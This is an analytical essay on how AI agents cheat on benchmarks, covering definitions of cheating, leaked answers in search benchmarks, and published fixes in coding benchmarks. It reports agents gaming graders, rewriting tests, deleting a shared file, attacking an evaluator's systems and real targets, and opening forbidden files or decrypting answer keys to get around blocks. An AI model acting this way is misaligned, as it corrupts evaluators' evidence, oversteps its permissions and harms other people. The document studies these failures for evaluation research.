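A definition of cheating has to allow for tests of search, such as BrowseComp, in which agents are supposed to look up the answers. Han and colleagues recommend benchmarks of this kind for search agents because people use such agents to find current information and research topics. If looking up an answer were enough to count as cheating, every correct answer an agent found on BrowseComp would be a cheat, and it would be impossible to test search agents fairly on the work people use them for.

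A defender could limit the definition to tests that are not about searching, but the definition would then lose much of its simplicity, because evaluators would first have to know what each test is for. It would also be closer to CAISI's definition, since a lookup would be cheating only if it conflicted with what the evaluator wanted to measure.

An agent can also cheat without looking anything up. In one CAISI test, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known software flaw by sending a request formatted to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, the model sent random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so it counted this as a success. In a CheatBench task, an interviewer asks the agent to factor a large number without using code, so writing a program to do it is cheating.

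*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes another example from the AI safety company Gray Swan. An agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, which in its tests includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

A defender of the simple definition could fairly reply to these examples that it may be meant only for lookups, with other definitions covering other misconduct. The search benchmark is a stronger counterexample because it involves a lookup and the definition still misclassifies it.

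### The best case for the simple definition

An evaluator can state the simple definition in one sentence of a prompt, and a developer can understand it without learning measurement theory. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that instructions such as "Do your own work" or "Don't look up answers online" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

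Phan and colleagues tested two short reminders on four agents. The first told the agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work. With this reminder, the average CheatBench score fell from 47% to 4% for GPT-6 Astra, from 46% to 16% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 37% to 22% for Muse Spark 1.3, but rose from 75% to 80% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The second reminder, "Don't cheat!", produced lower scores than the first for all four agents, including 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

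These results support short instructions in general more than a ban on lookups. "Don't cheat!" worked better than the more specific reminder even though it does not define cheating, which suggests that at least some agents can act on a broad norm once the prompt draws attention to it. Neither reminder mentioned looking things up, so the experiment does not show how well banning lookups would have worked.

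A lookup is also easier to detect than a breach of common-sense norms. Search queries and page addresses appear in the transcript, and a reviewer can often match them to a known solution. CheatBench's judges need much longer instructions. In its mathematics tasks, an agent may download an archive that claims to contain a proof and list the names of the files inside, but it cheats if it reads even the first few bytes of a file. A failed attempt to read the archive counts as cheating in one version of the task but not in the other. The simple definition still requires some judgment, because someone has to decide whether a page contained the answer. For example, a visit to GitHub is weak evidence of a lookup if the agent also uses GitHub for documentation.

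The strongest point in the definition's favor is that it is hard to argue around, because it depends on whether an agent opened a page containing the fix. When AISI asked models about actions it had classed as cheating, the models often described them as allowed. A developer with a disappointing score could make the same argument if the rule were an unwritten norm. If the definition rested on the evaluator's intent, an evaluator who liked a result could decide afterwards that the lookup was acceptable all along.

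These are all advantages of a good rule. Speed limits catch some safe drivers, but they are still worth having because drivers can understand them and police can enforce them. An evaluator who wants to test unaided repair can reasonably write "do not look up the fix" in the prompt and treat any breach as cheating. But the lookup is then cheating because that test forbids it, which is how AISI defines cheating. The same rule would not work on a search benchmark, where looking things up is the task.

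### Three questions that the word merges

Someone who accuses an agent of cheating may mean that its score is not valid evidence for the claim it is used to support, that the model broke a rule it could have known about, or that the test's designer left a loophole. These problems often occur together, but an evaluator needs to check for each separately.

A score that relies on a remembered fix is not valid evidence that the model can make new repairs, but the model broke no rule by using it. The designer caused this problem by choosing a bug that the maintainers had publicly fixed years before. Copying the later release invalidates the score in the same way. Whether the model could have known not to copy it depends on how much guidance one thinks a sentence about a job interview gives.

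A model can also break a rule without affecting its score. CAISI saw agents change the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restored the files before grading, so the scores were still sound. An employer would still want to know that the agent had tried to rewrite the tests.

In another case the designer and the model were both at fault. AISI accidentally misconfigured a cyber task so that no agent could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually tried unsuccessfully to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service. Honest work failed because of the mistake in the task, but that does not excuse attacking the evaluator.

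In sport, too, a result can be misleading without being dishonest. Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play* summarises the philosopher Nicholas Dixon's account of failed contests, in which the winner is not necessarily the better competitor. Cheating can cause this, but so can bad luck, or gamesmanship such as a deliberate foul that gains more than the penalty costs. A team that wins on a lucky bounce hasn't cheated, even though the score is a poor guide to which team is better. Similarly, a model hasn't cheated just because its test happens to contain a bug from its training data, though its score may be misleading.

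The answers also call for different remedies. An invalid score should be corrected or excluded. A broken rule is information about the model, and its developer may be able to address the behavior in training. The test's designer should close any gap, whether or not the agent that found it is judged to have cheated. NIST points out that an open gap makes comparisons unfair, because models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely score lower than models that exploit the gap.

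Closing gaps in a test can also mean accepting more solutions. *CVE-Bench v2.0* explains that the developers of this benchmark of software exploits wanted to stop agents from succeeding through shortcuts "or legitimate paths that our evaluation doesn't capture". For example, an agent might exploit a program in a genuine way that the designer never thought of. The benchmark then fails to measure what its designer had in mind, but it would be odd to blame the agent for doing the task well.

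A model may believe something that it could have known was false. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses two reports of Claude agents that attacked real targets on the internet during cyber tests, sometimes apparently believing that the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic described the incidents it reported as closer to a failure of the test set-up and its operation than of the model's alignment. The post's author thinks they could be serious alignment failures, depending on the details. If the evidence plainly showed an agent that a target was real, the agent should still count as having broken the rule, even if it believed the target was simulated. If the evaluator had told the agent that everything it could reach was simulated, the evaluator would be mostly responsible.

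### Why a shortcut can be wrong in a test and right at work

The philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of game-playing helps explain why the same lookup can be cheating in one place and good practice in another. *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game* (Wolf-Root, 2018) quotes and defends this definition. According to Suits, a player tries to achieve some state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favor of less efficient ones, and players accept them only because they make the activity possible. In golf, the aim is to get a ball into a hole, and carrying it there would be much easier but would not be playing golf.

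A test of unaided repair has a similar structure. The goal is to stop a date library from crashing, and the most efficient way is to copy the maintainers' fix. The evaluator forbids copying because otherwise the test would not measure repair. An employer has no such reason to forbid it, so a programmer who refused to look at the published fix would be turning the work into a game at the employer's expense.

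The comparison is not exact. Suits's players accept the rules for the sake of the game, whereas an agent has not agreed to any rules and may not know it is being tested. The evaluator also imposes the rules to obtain evidence, not for their own sake. But in both cases the rule against using the more efficient method has a purpose only within the activity, which is enough to explain why the same act is fine elsewhere.

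Wolf-Root distinguishes constitutive rules, which determine what counts as playing a game, from regulative rules, which a player can break and still be playing, at the cost of a penalty. A footballer who passes to a teammate in an offside position loses possession but is still playing football. In CheatBench's GeoGuessr task, the agent may check its guess as often as it likes, but each check counts against it in the ranking, which is similar to a penalty. Reading the file of coordinates is more like breaking a constitutive rule, such as golf's ban on carrying the ball, because the agent is no longer locating the photograph from visual clues.

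Wolf-Root concludes that a golfer who nudges the ball with her foot is not playing golf at that moment. He accepts that this conflicts with the ordinary view that only someone playing a game can cheat at it. Applied to a test, his argument implies that an agent is not being tested on repair while it copies the fix. Its pass would then be no evidence of repair skill, not even weak evidence.

In *Cheating*, Green (2004) draws on law and morality to define cheating by two elements. First, the cheater breaks a rule that is mandatory, fair and evenly enforced, and that tells people how to act rather than defining the practice or guiding those who make decisions in it. Second, the cheater breaks the rule with the intent to gain an advantage over someone with whom they are in a cooperative relationship governed by rules.

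A job candidate who secretly copies a solution after being told to work alone meets both conditions, because the rule is clear and applies to every candidate, and the deception puts the others at a disadvantage. The programmer who copies the maintainers' fix at work meets neither, since the job has no rule against it and copying disadvantages nobody. Green and Wolf-Root disagree about which kind of rule a cheater breaks, but on both accounts it has to be a rule of the activity the person is doing, so exam rules do not apply to the programmer at work.

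Green's account is harder to apply to an AI agent. When the prompt has no instructions about the web, there may be no mandatory rule to break. Enforcement can also be uneven, as it was when CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and other evaluators ran it without. It is also unclear whom the agent would gain an advantage over. Its developer may benefit from a higher leaderboard rank, but the agent may have no information about any leaderboard.

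Green separates cheating from other wrongs, including disobedience and deception, which may better describe some runs. An agent that searches for the fix after the evaluator has told it not to has disobeyed. If it then presents the fix as its own work, it has also misled the evaluator. The evaluator can check both charges against the transcript without deciding whether the agent was competing with anybody.

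### Whether "cheating" implies intent

Green's second element, an intent to gain an unfair advantage, is the basis of a common objection to saying that AI agents cheat. The objection is that evaluators should not say a model cheated if they cannot establish what it intended. AISI replies that it applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", and NIST sets intent aside because a score can be misleading regardless of what the model intended.

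Evaluators can define "cheating" as a technical term, but readers will still understand it in its ordinary sense. A company choosing a model may read that it cheated in half its runs and conclude that it is dishonest. If the model looked up answers in those runs and the prompt never mentioned the web, the figure reflects the test's design at least as much as the model's character.

However, a neutral term would hide some important behavior. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checker rejected seven of its designs, the model found a file of a colleague's submitted designs. According to the recorded summary of its reasoning, it concluded that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that "I shouldn't look at or copy it". Its next command opened the file. "Contamination" would be a poor word for this, because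 the model didn't open the file by accident.

A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of intent because it may not reflect what produced the action. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the actions it classed as cheating. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described those actions as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the task.

Phan and colleagues looked for signs that agents suspected their honesty was being tested. Agents cheated in 75% of the runs in which they voiced this suspicion and in 62% of the runs in which they did not. Finding the planted clue may explain the difference, because it makes an agent more likely to become suspicious and also gives it more opportunity to cheat. Suspicion therefore did not prevent cheating, but the comparison does not show that agents cheated knowingly or out of defiance.

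An evaluator can mostly avoid judging a model's intentions by asking whether it broke a rule it could have known. The prompt and transcript are usually enough to answer that. If the prompt told the model not to look for the existing fix for a bug and the model searched for it anyway, "cheating" is a fair word even for someone who doubts that models have intentions, just as one can say a chess program made an illegal move. If the prompt didn't forbid this and the model read the fix in a later release of the software, "solution contamination" describes the problem with the score without accusing the model of anything.

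## Telling useful sources from leaked answers

An agent usually scores higher with web access. Part of the gain comes from documentation, research papers and other sources that the agent would also have in real use. Another part may come from leaks, which are pages that reveal a task's answer and that the evaluator did not want the agent to use. If leaks account for little of the gain, the score can still show how well the agent works with normal resources.

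An evaluator can easily measure how much web access raises an agent's score by running the agent with access (open-book) and without it (closed-book) and subtracting the second score from the first. To find how much of that gain came from leaked answers, the evaluator blocks the leaks and reruns the questions on which the agent retrieved one. The drop in accuracy on those questions, multiplied by their share of the test, is the number of points the leaks added to the overall score.

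Suppose an agent retrieves leaked answers to 10% of the questions, and blocking the leaks cuts its accuracy on those questions from 90% to 50%. The leaks then raised its overall score by 4 percentage points (40 points on a tenth of the questions). The gain is much less than 10 points because the agent could answer half of the affected questions without the leaks.

### Scale AI's experiment with three search agents

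Han and colleagues took these measurements in May and June 2025 on three Perplexity agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its programming interface lets a tester block sites, restrict an agent to listed sites and filter pages by date. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, which hosted the leaked copies. Han and colleagues suspect that those companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The leak rates below therefore apply only to Perplexity's agents.

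The agents took three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times). They received the same prompts as models without web access.

To find leaks, Han and colleagues logged the address of every source an agent retrieved. They flagged a question if any address contained both "huggingface" and a version of the benchmark's name, such as "hle" or "gpqa". This check misses copies on other sites and copies under other names. It could also flag an unrelated Hugging Face page with "athlete" in its address, because that word contains "hle". Even a match with a real copy doesn't establish that the agent used the answer.

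On Humanity's Last Exam, the check flagged about 3.4% of questions for all three agents. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and ranged from 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA.

The difference in accuracy between flagged and unflagged questions varied by benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every flagged question right, but they did so well on the rest that the difference was only about 7 points and not statistically significant. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the flagged questions and sometimes lower.

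This kind of comparison can't isolate the effect of a leak, because the flagged questions may be easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed that leaks had helped Sonar Deep Research on GPQA, an effect that didn't appear in the first comparison.

If the 15% means percentage points, the effect on the whole score is small. Sonar Deep Research completed 2,379 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and 80 of them were flagged. A 15-point drop on those 80 is 12 fewer correct answers, or 0.5% of the 2,379. The same drop on flagged questions would lower a SimpleQA score by less than 0.2 points and a GPQA score by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

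The half point gained from Hugging Face leaks can matter near the top of a leaderboard. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. But half a point is a small part of what search contributed, since web access roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on that benchmark. In a hypothetical rise from 7% to 21%, the leaks would account for half a point of the 14-point gain.

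The half point is probably too low an estimate for all leaks. The check covered one site, and an agent that could no longer reach the Hugging Face copy may have found another elsewhere during the rerun.

### Why the rest of the gain is hard to classify

Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under five search conditions. The table gives the pattern on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA.

| Condition | What the agent could search | Result |
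|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest scores |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Slightly below the default |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the benchmark's release | Below the default, but well above no search |
| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | Well below the date cutoff |
| No search | Nothing | Far below the default |

GPQA scores hardly changed in any condition, which suggests that the agents could already answer most of the questions they were capable of answering without searching. The other two benchmarks include many questions that depend on particular facts, which a search engine is good at finding. This is probably why most of the gain remained when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face.

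However, the remaining gain may still include leaks, because papers, blogs and other sites also reprint benchmark questions. Agents scored lower under the date cutoff, which suggests that pages from after a benchmark's release had helped them. Some of those pages may discuss or copy the questions, while others may be new research or updated reference articles that a user would want an agent to find. The drop in scores can't show how much each kind of page contributed.

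The date cutoff can also miss pages that it should block. Perplexity's filter relies on the dates in pages' metadata, so a page with no date can get through. A page older than the benchmark isn't necessarily harmless either, because people often write benchmark questions from material already online. The page may contain the passage that a question came from, or even the question itself.

These experiments therefore give only a range for the effect of leaks on a score. The low end is the part traced to Hugging Face, and the high end is the whole difference between open-book and closed-book scores. Narrowing the range requires examining what the retrieved pages contained.

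### Three levels of leakage

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a June 2026 study by researchers at Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University, examined the pages. It sorts leaks into three levels by how much they reveal:

1. Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when a search returns an address that points to a benchmark, for example by containing its name. The agent has not opened the page yet.
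2. Question-context leakage occurs when a retrieved page contains the question's exact wording or very specific background to it, but not the answer.
3. Explicit answer leakage occurs when a retrieved page contains both the question and its correct answer.

The researchers used a different detector for each level. For metadata, they matched web addresses against a list of patterns, including Hugging Face datasets, everything on GitHub, flashcard sites such as Quizlet, and words such as "quiz" and "test". For question context, they found the longest run of text that a page shared with the question and divided its length by the question's length. For explicit answers, they had the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro judge whether a page reproduced long passages of the question and paired them with the right answer. They told it to ignore practice questions with different patient details and articles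 that only help a reader deduce the answer.

They then checked the explicit-answer judge against human reviewers. On a sample of 160 questions, everything it flagged was a real leak, but it missed about one leak in six. On a second benchmark, about 95% of its flags were correct.

The main experiment used Alibaba's own agent, Tongyi Deep Research, because it exposes its full transcripts. The agent took six medical and scientific benchmarks, both with and without web access. The last column of the table shows the number of questions on which the agent retrieved an explicit answer.

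| Benchmark | Questions | Score without web | Score with web | Explicit answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 (7.7%) |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 (0.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 (2.0%) |
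| Medbullets (practice questions) | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 (3.0%) |

Explicit answers had a strong effect. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time before it opened a page with the answer and 90% of the time afterwards. The 8% figure is artificially low because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not proposed an answer yet. Even so, the agent often dropped its own line of reasoning once it had seen the answer.

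Suspicious addresses were a much weaker sign. They turned up on 72 of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, usually without leading to an answer. The agent did better on questions with such an address in four of the six benchmarks and worse in the other two. Leak rates based on addresses alone may therefore be unreliable. This includes the 3.4% that Han and colleagues found, although their check was much narrower because it required both Hugging Face and the benchmark's name.

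#### How much the leaks raised the scores

The study's headline finding, based on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, is that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions without a suspicious address (20.8%). If so, it is weak evidence of inflation, because chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. The agent also retrieved explicit answers to only three of the questions. Even if it would have failed all three without them, its score would have dropped by only 2 points, to 22.8%.

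MedMCQA provides better evidence, because the agent retrieved explicit answers to 507 of its questions. The study's figures imply that the agent got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the rest. If the agent would have got 85% of the 507 right without the leaks, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score. If it would have done only as well as it did without web access, they added a little over 5. Both estimates assume the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, which nobody has checked by blocking the leaks and rerunning the questions. On either estimate, the leaks account for well under half of the 15 points the agent gained from the web.

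A high leak rate can also raise a score very little. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web access and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. They still make the 99% useless as evidence of how well Gemini searches medical literature.

### Whether finding the source article is a leak

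The study gives the article a question was written from as an example of question-context leakage, but its instructions to the judge treat literature that helps an agent deduce an answer as legitimate. This inconsistency reflects a real difficulty, because the same article can be a shortcut or the result of good research.

The article might count as a leak because it may answer the question completely. If somebody wrote the question from one sentence in a paper, an agent that finds the sentence only has to match it to the question. The agent's success would be poor evidence that it can reason about a medical problem that no paper has solved.

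On the other hand, finding the relevant paper is much of what people want from a research agent. A doctor who asks whether a treatment works would be glad to get the trial that tested it. The article also doesn't count as contamination under Han and colleagues' definition, which covers only material derived from the test set, because here the test derives from the article.

Whether finding a source counts as cheating can depend on how the test is set up. PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical research questions, is based on abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. In the original task, a model receives the abstract and has to answer yes, no or maybe. The researchers gave 100 of these questions to Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that searches curated sources such as PubMed, and counted leaks on 65 of them. (The study's main text gives 78%.) If a leak was just the original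 abstract, the agent had found what the original task would have given it. Without the abstract, the questions could reasonably test either medical reasoning or literature search, and finding the abstract counts against the agent only in a test of reasoning.

The same agent had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. Those questions come from licensing exams, and copies circulate on exam-preparation sites that Valyu seems not to search. A restricted set of sources therefore prevents leaks only if the test's questions didn't come from those sources.

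A page from an exam-preparation site is easier to judge than a research article. The page describes an invented patient and answers a multiple-choice question about them. Like a benchmark's patch file, it is useless outside the test, whereas a published trial may help with thousands of real patients.

When an agent finds a source article, the evaluator can ask what work the agent still had to do. If the article reports measurements and the agent had to draw the conclusion itself, the result is some evidence of reasoning. If the article states the answer, the result is evidence of search, and an evaluator who wanted to measure reasoning shouldn't count it.

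Question context without an answer may not help much. Tongyi Deep Research got 62% right on the 115 MedMCQA questions where it retrieved such context but no explicit answer, and 84% right on those where it found only a suspicious web address. This doesn't mean that the context was harmful, because an agent struggling with a hard question probably searches longer and finds more pages. The detector also looks for shared wording, so it would miss an article that reports the same finding in different words. The effect of source articles on scores is therefore mostly unmeasured.

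Question context is more useful as a warning. On four of the benchmarks, an agent that had retrieved it was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to retrieve the explicit answer at any later step. A reviewer who finds in a transcript a page with the question's wording should therefore check the later steps for the answer.

### When the benchmark is a test of search

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent must answer by searching the open web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 86.81% for a set-up in which one agent divides the work among others that search the web, read pages and run code.

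In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the score after an improved method for detecting cheating flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. This time the model got 8 of the 11 right, which lowered its score to 86.57%.

Answers leak on this benchmark in two ways. Usually, a search returns a page that happens to contain the answer. Less often, the leak takes more initiative from the model, as in the two cases described earlier, in which it decrypted the answer key.

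Two questions can change a score on this benchmark by at most 0.16 points, so this behavior barely affects the score. It still matters because blocking every page that prints an answer doesn't stop a model that can identify the test and decrypt its answer file, and a more capable model might do this more often.

The corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, were slightly larger. Anthropic again flagged 11 solutions from the multi-agent set-up, but only 5 were still correct after the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. A weaker model may depend more on leaks because it can find fewer answers without them. But with only 11 questions for each model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

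#### Why the line is hardest to draw here

On Humanity's Last Exam, a page that contains the exact answer to a question is suspicious, at least if the question was meant to require reasoning. On BrowseComp, a legitimate search also leads to a page that contains the answer, so a detector that flagged every such page would flag all the honest successes too. A leaked page and a legitimate source may give the same name or date and differ only in why somebody published them, so a reviewer has to check whether the page quotes the question or mentions the benchmark.

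The agent's search terms aren't enough to show whether it was looking for the test, either. Searching for a distinctive phrase from the question is the quickest way to find a page that reprints the question, but it is also ordinary good search technique.

A closed-book run is less useful for BrowseComp than for other benchmarks. It shows how many answers the model remembers, but the size of the gain from web access can't be used to detect leaks, because the whole gain is supposed to come from search. A date cutoff could help more. The evidence for each answer was online when the question was written, whereas pages that print the benchmark's answers appeared later. A cutoff at the benchmark's release would therefore remove the leaks and keep most of the evidence, though it could exclude evidence on pages that have since moved and miss leaks on undated pages.

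Some runs mix honest search and leakage. An agent might narrow a question down to two candidates through an hour of real research, then open a page that contains the answer. Anthropic's rerun tests whether the agent can succeed without that page. This is a good way to correct the score, but an agent can fail a single rerun through bad luck. The rerun also doesn't show whether the agent behaved properly the first time.

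### Published fixes in coding benchmarks

In coding benchmarks, the leaked answer is usually the maintainers' own fix (lookup 4 in the date library example). CAISI reviewed its own logs and found agents reading such fixes, and later studies have measured how much this raises scores.

Adams and colleagues describe an agent that found the reference solution to a SWE-Bench Pro task in the project's stored history. The agent searched the descriptions of all recorded changes, including those made after the starting version, for the name of a function mentioned in the task. More than one later change matched, so the agent picked the one that seemed most relevant, listed the files it affected, and displayed it in full. Adams and colleagues found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench, another benchmark built from public bug reports, and a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several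 programming languages.

Adams and colleagues deleted each project's later history from the task files, so some agents tried to copy the project from GitHub. When the researchers blocked GitHub, agents looked in web archives, in Bitbucket (another code-hosting site) and in the registries programmers install packages from.

One of these attempts is hard to call a leak. An agent repairing a faulty function in astropy, an astronomy library, tried to download another release to read its version of the function. The agent described that release as much older than the code under repair. If that was correct, a programmer who faced the bug when it was first reported could have done the same. Package registries hold both old and new releases, so an evaluator has to check which release an agent opened before deciding whether it looked up the fix.

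#### What training adds

The model in which Adams and colleagues investigated a jump of about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro was still in training and had been rewarded for passing such tasks. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a study from Amazon's cloud division, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness in finished models from several developers and found that the leaked history raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by up to 6.9%.

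The difference makes sense if most models only use the history when they happen to come across it, while training on leaky tasks teaches a model to look there first. For a figure in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained another model, Qwen3-32B, on task files that still contained the later changes, and counted the commands it used during training to search a project's whole history. Xiaomi concluded that models given such files tend to earn rewards by looking at the later changes.

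A leak in a training task can do more damage than a leak in a test. An evaluator can correct a test score by closing the leak and rerunning the test, but a model that has learned to search for existing fixes also does so on other benchmarks. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from Poolside, reports that all four agent benchmarks it uses had some form of leak, through either project histories or web search. Poolside removed the histories before producing its published scores.

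#### Cursor's scores with and without access

Jain measured the combined effect of giving agents a project's history and open web access. The standard set-up provided both, while the strict one replaced the history with a single starting version and blocked all connections except to package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard | Strict | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
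| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Such uneven drops can change a ranking. Composer 2.5, Cursor's model, ranked ninth of the 18 configurations Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual in the standard set-up and last in the strict one. This result is more credible because Cursor gains nothing by publishing it. But Cursor does have an interest in the wider conclusion, since Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives Cursor's own benchmark as an example.

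Jain also had an AI agent read the transcripts of all 731 Opus 4.8 Max runs on SWE-Bench Pro without telling it which had passed. The agent judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs, or about 400 tasks. With the access closed, the model solved only about 100 fewer tasks. If those 100 were all among the 400, the model could repair roughly three-quarters of the 400 bugs without looking up the fix.

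*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for an unnamed frontier model that had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. In both studies, the agents copied far more often than they needed to. The share of runs with a copied fix therefore greatly overstates how much copying raised the score, just as the share of questions with a leaked answer did for Gemini on MedQA.

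#### What the drop leaves out

The drop between Jain's two set-ups is only an approximate measure of copying. Some of it may come from losing online documentation and forums, which programmers normally have but the strict set-up also blocks. Some copying may also have continued under the strict set-up, because a package registry can supply a newer release that contains the fix. These errors work in opposite directions, and Jain's figures don't show which is larger. Jain adds that the drop depends on the prompt, since agents looked for existing fixes more often when told not to stop working.

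Faulty tasks complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* identifies 141 tasks whose hidden tests require something the instructions never mention, such as an exact name or error message. An agent that writes a sensible repair can fail such a test, but one that copies the maintainers' fix will pass, because the tests were written to fit that fix. When scores drop after the fix is blocked, part of the drop may reflect bad tasks rather than a lack of skill.

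Results on the repaired benchmark support this explanation. After the faulty tasks were corrected or removed, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks without network access. The repairs can't fully account for this score, because Claude Opus 5 is newer than the models Jain tested and its training data may have included some of the fixes.

Opus 5 also looked for existing fixes much less often than Opus 4.8 Max. When the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* team left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Jain found that Opus 4.8 Max retrieved fixes from the web in 57% of runs. The two teams used different prompts and software, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they are a reason to doubt that Jain's main conclusion, that newer models look up fixes more often than older ones, will hold for every new model.

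## Choosing what the agent can reach and which tasks to set

An evaluator can keep answers away from an agent by limiting what it can reach or by setting tasks whose answers nobody has published. Limiting access usually takes less work because it works with existing benchmarks. The access condition, meaning what the agent can reach during a test, can range from no connection to the open web.

### Offline, or with a short list of sites

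An offline agent has only the files the evaluator puts on its machine. An offline setup suits a test of whether the agent can solve new problems, and it makes runs easy to repeat because the files stay the same.

Cutting off internet access makes the test less realistic. The evaluator has to install every package in advance, and the agent can't check details online. On the date library task, it might fail because it gets wrong how Python stores a half-hour offset, which a programmer would look up in a minute. Giving the agent a saved copy of the documentation solves most of this problem.

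An agent can still find the answer during an offline test if it is already on the machine. CAISI recommends removing git histories and any configuration files that reveal solutions. Going offline also doesn't prevent a model from using a fix it remembers from training.

An allowlist is slightly more open. The agent can connect only to the sites on the list. This works well for tests of job performance if people in the job rely on a few known sources. If their questions are unpredictable, the evaluator has to guess which sites a good worker would need, and an agent that would have found help on an unlisted forum looks worse than it is. Runs are also a little harder to repeat, since listed sites change.

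CAISI runs its coding tests fully offline, but its security tests let agents install packages and visit specific listed domains. It thinks the choice depends on how often agents use the internet legitimately on a given kind of task, how often they misuse it, and how much each matters. In its transcripts, agents mostly used the internet to install packages. Other legitimate uses came up mainly in security tasks, so a complete ban would have blocked more legitimate use there. CAISI plans to keep monitoring which connections models attempt, in case the policy needs to change.

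The policy for coding is sensible if the score is meant to show how well an agent repairs code. For an employer, the same score is probably a low estimate, because its own agents would have web access.

Package installation is a weak point of any allowlist. On the date library task, a package installer fetches the newest release by default, and that release contains the fix. The evaluator can avoid this by running a private copy of the package registry, frozen at a date before the fix. Sites such as GitHub are harder to handle. They hold both documentation and fixes, so the evaluator has to allow or block individual pages.

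### A fixed collection of documents

An evaluator can also gather documents in advance and give the agent a search tool that covers only those. This suits tests of how well an agent searches and reasons from sources, because every agent searches the same documents no matter when it takes the test.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides such a collection for the questions in BrowseComp. Chen, Ma and colleagues objected to testing agents through commercial search services, which change constantly and don't disclose how they choose results. If one agent beats another, it may be because it used a better search service.

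BrowseComp comes with questions and answers but not with the pages that support them. Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 and asked it to find a web page for every clue. They dropped questions if o3 gave no usable evidence or a page wouldn't download, which left 1,005 of the original 1,266. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue and that a person could answer the whole question from them. They approved 830 questions.

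A collection of only supporting documents would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added distractors. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected up to 100 Google results for each. The full collection has 100,195 documents. The average question has 76 distractors and about six supporting documents, about three of which contain the answer.

#### What the fixed collection made measurable

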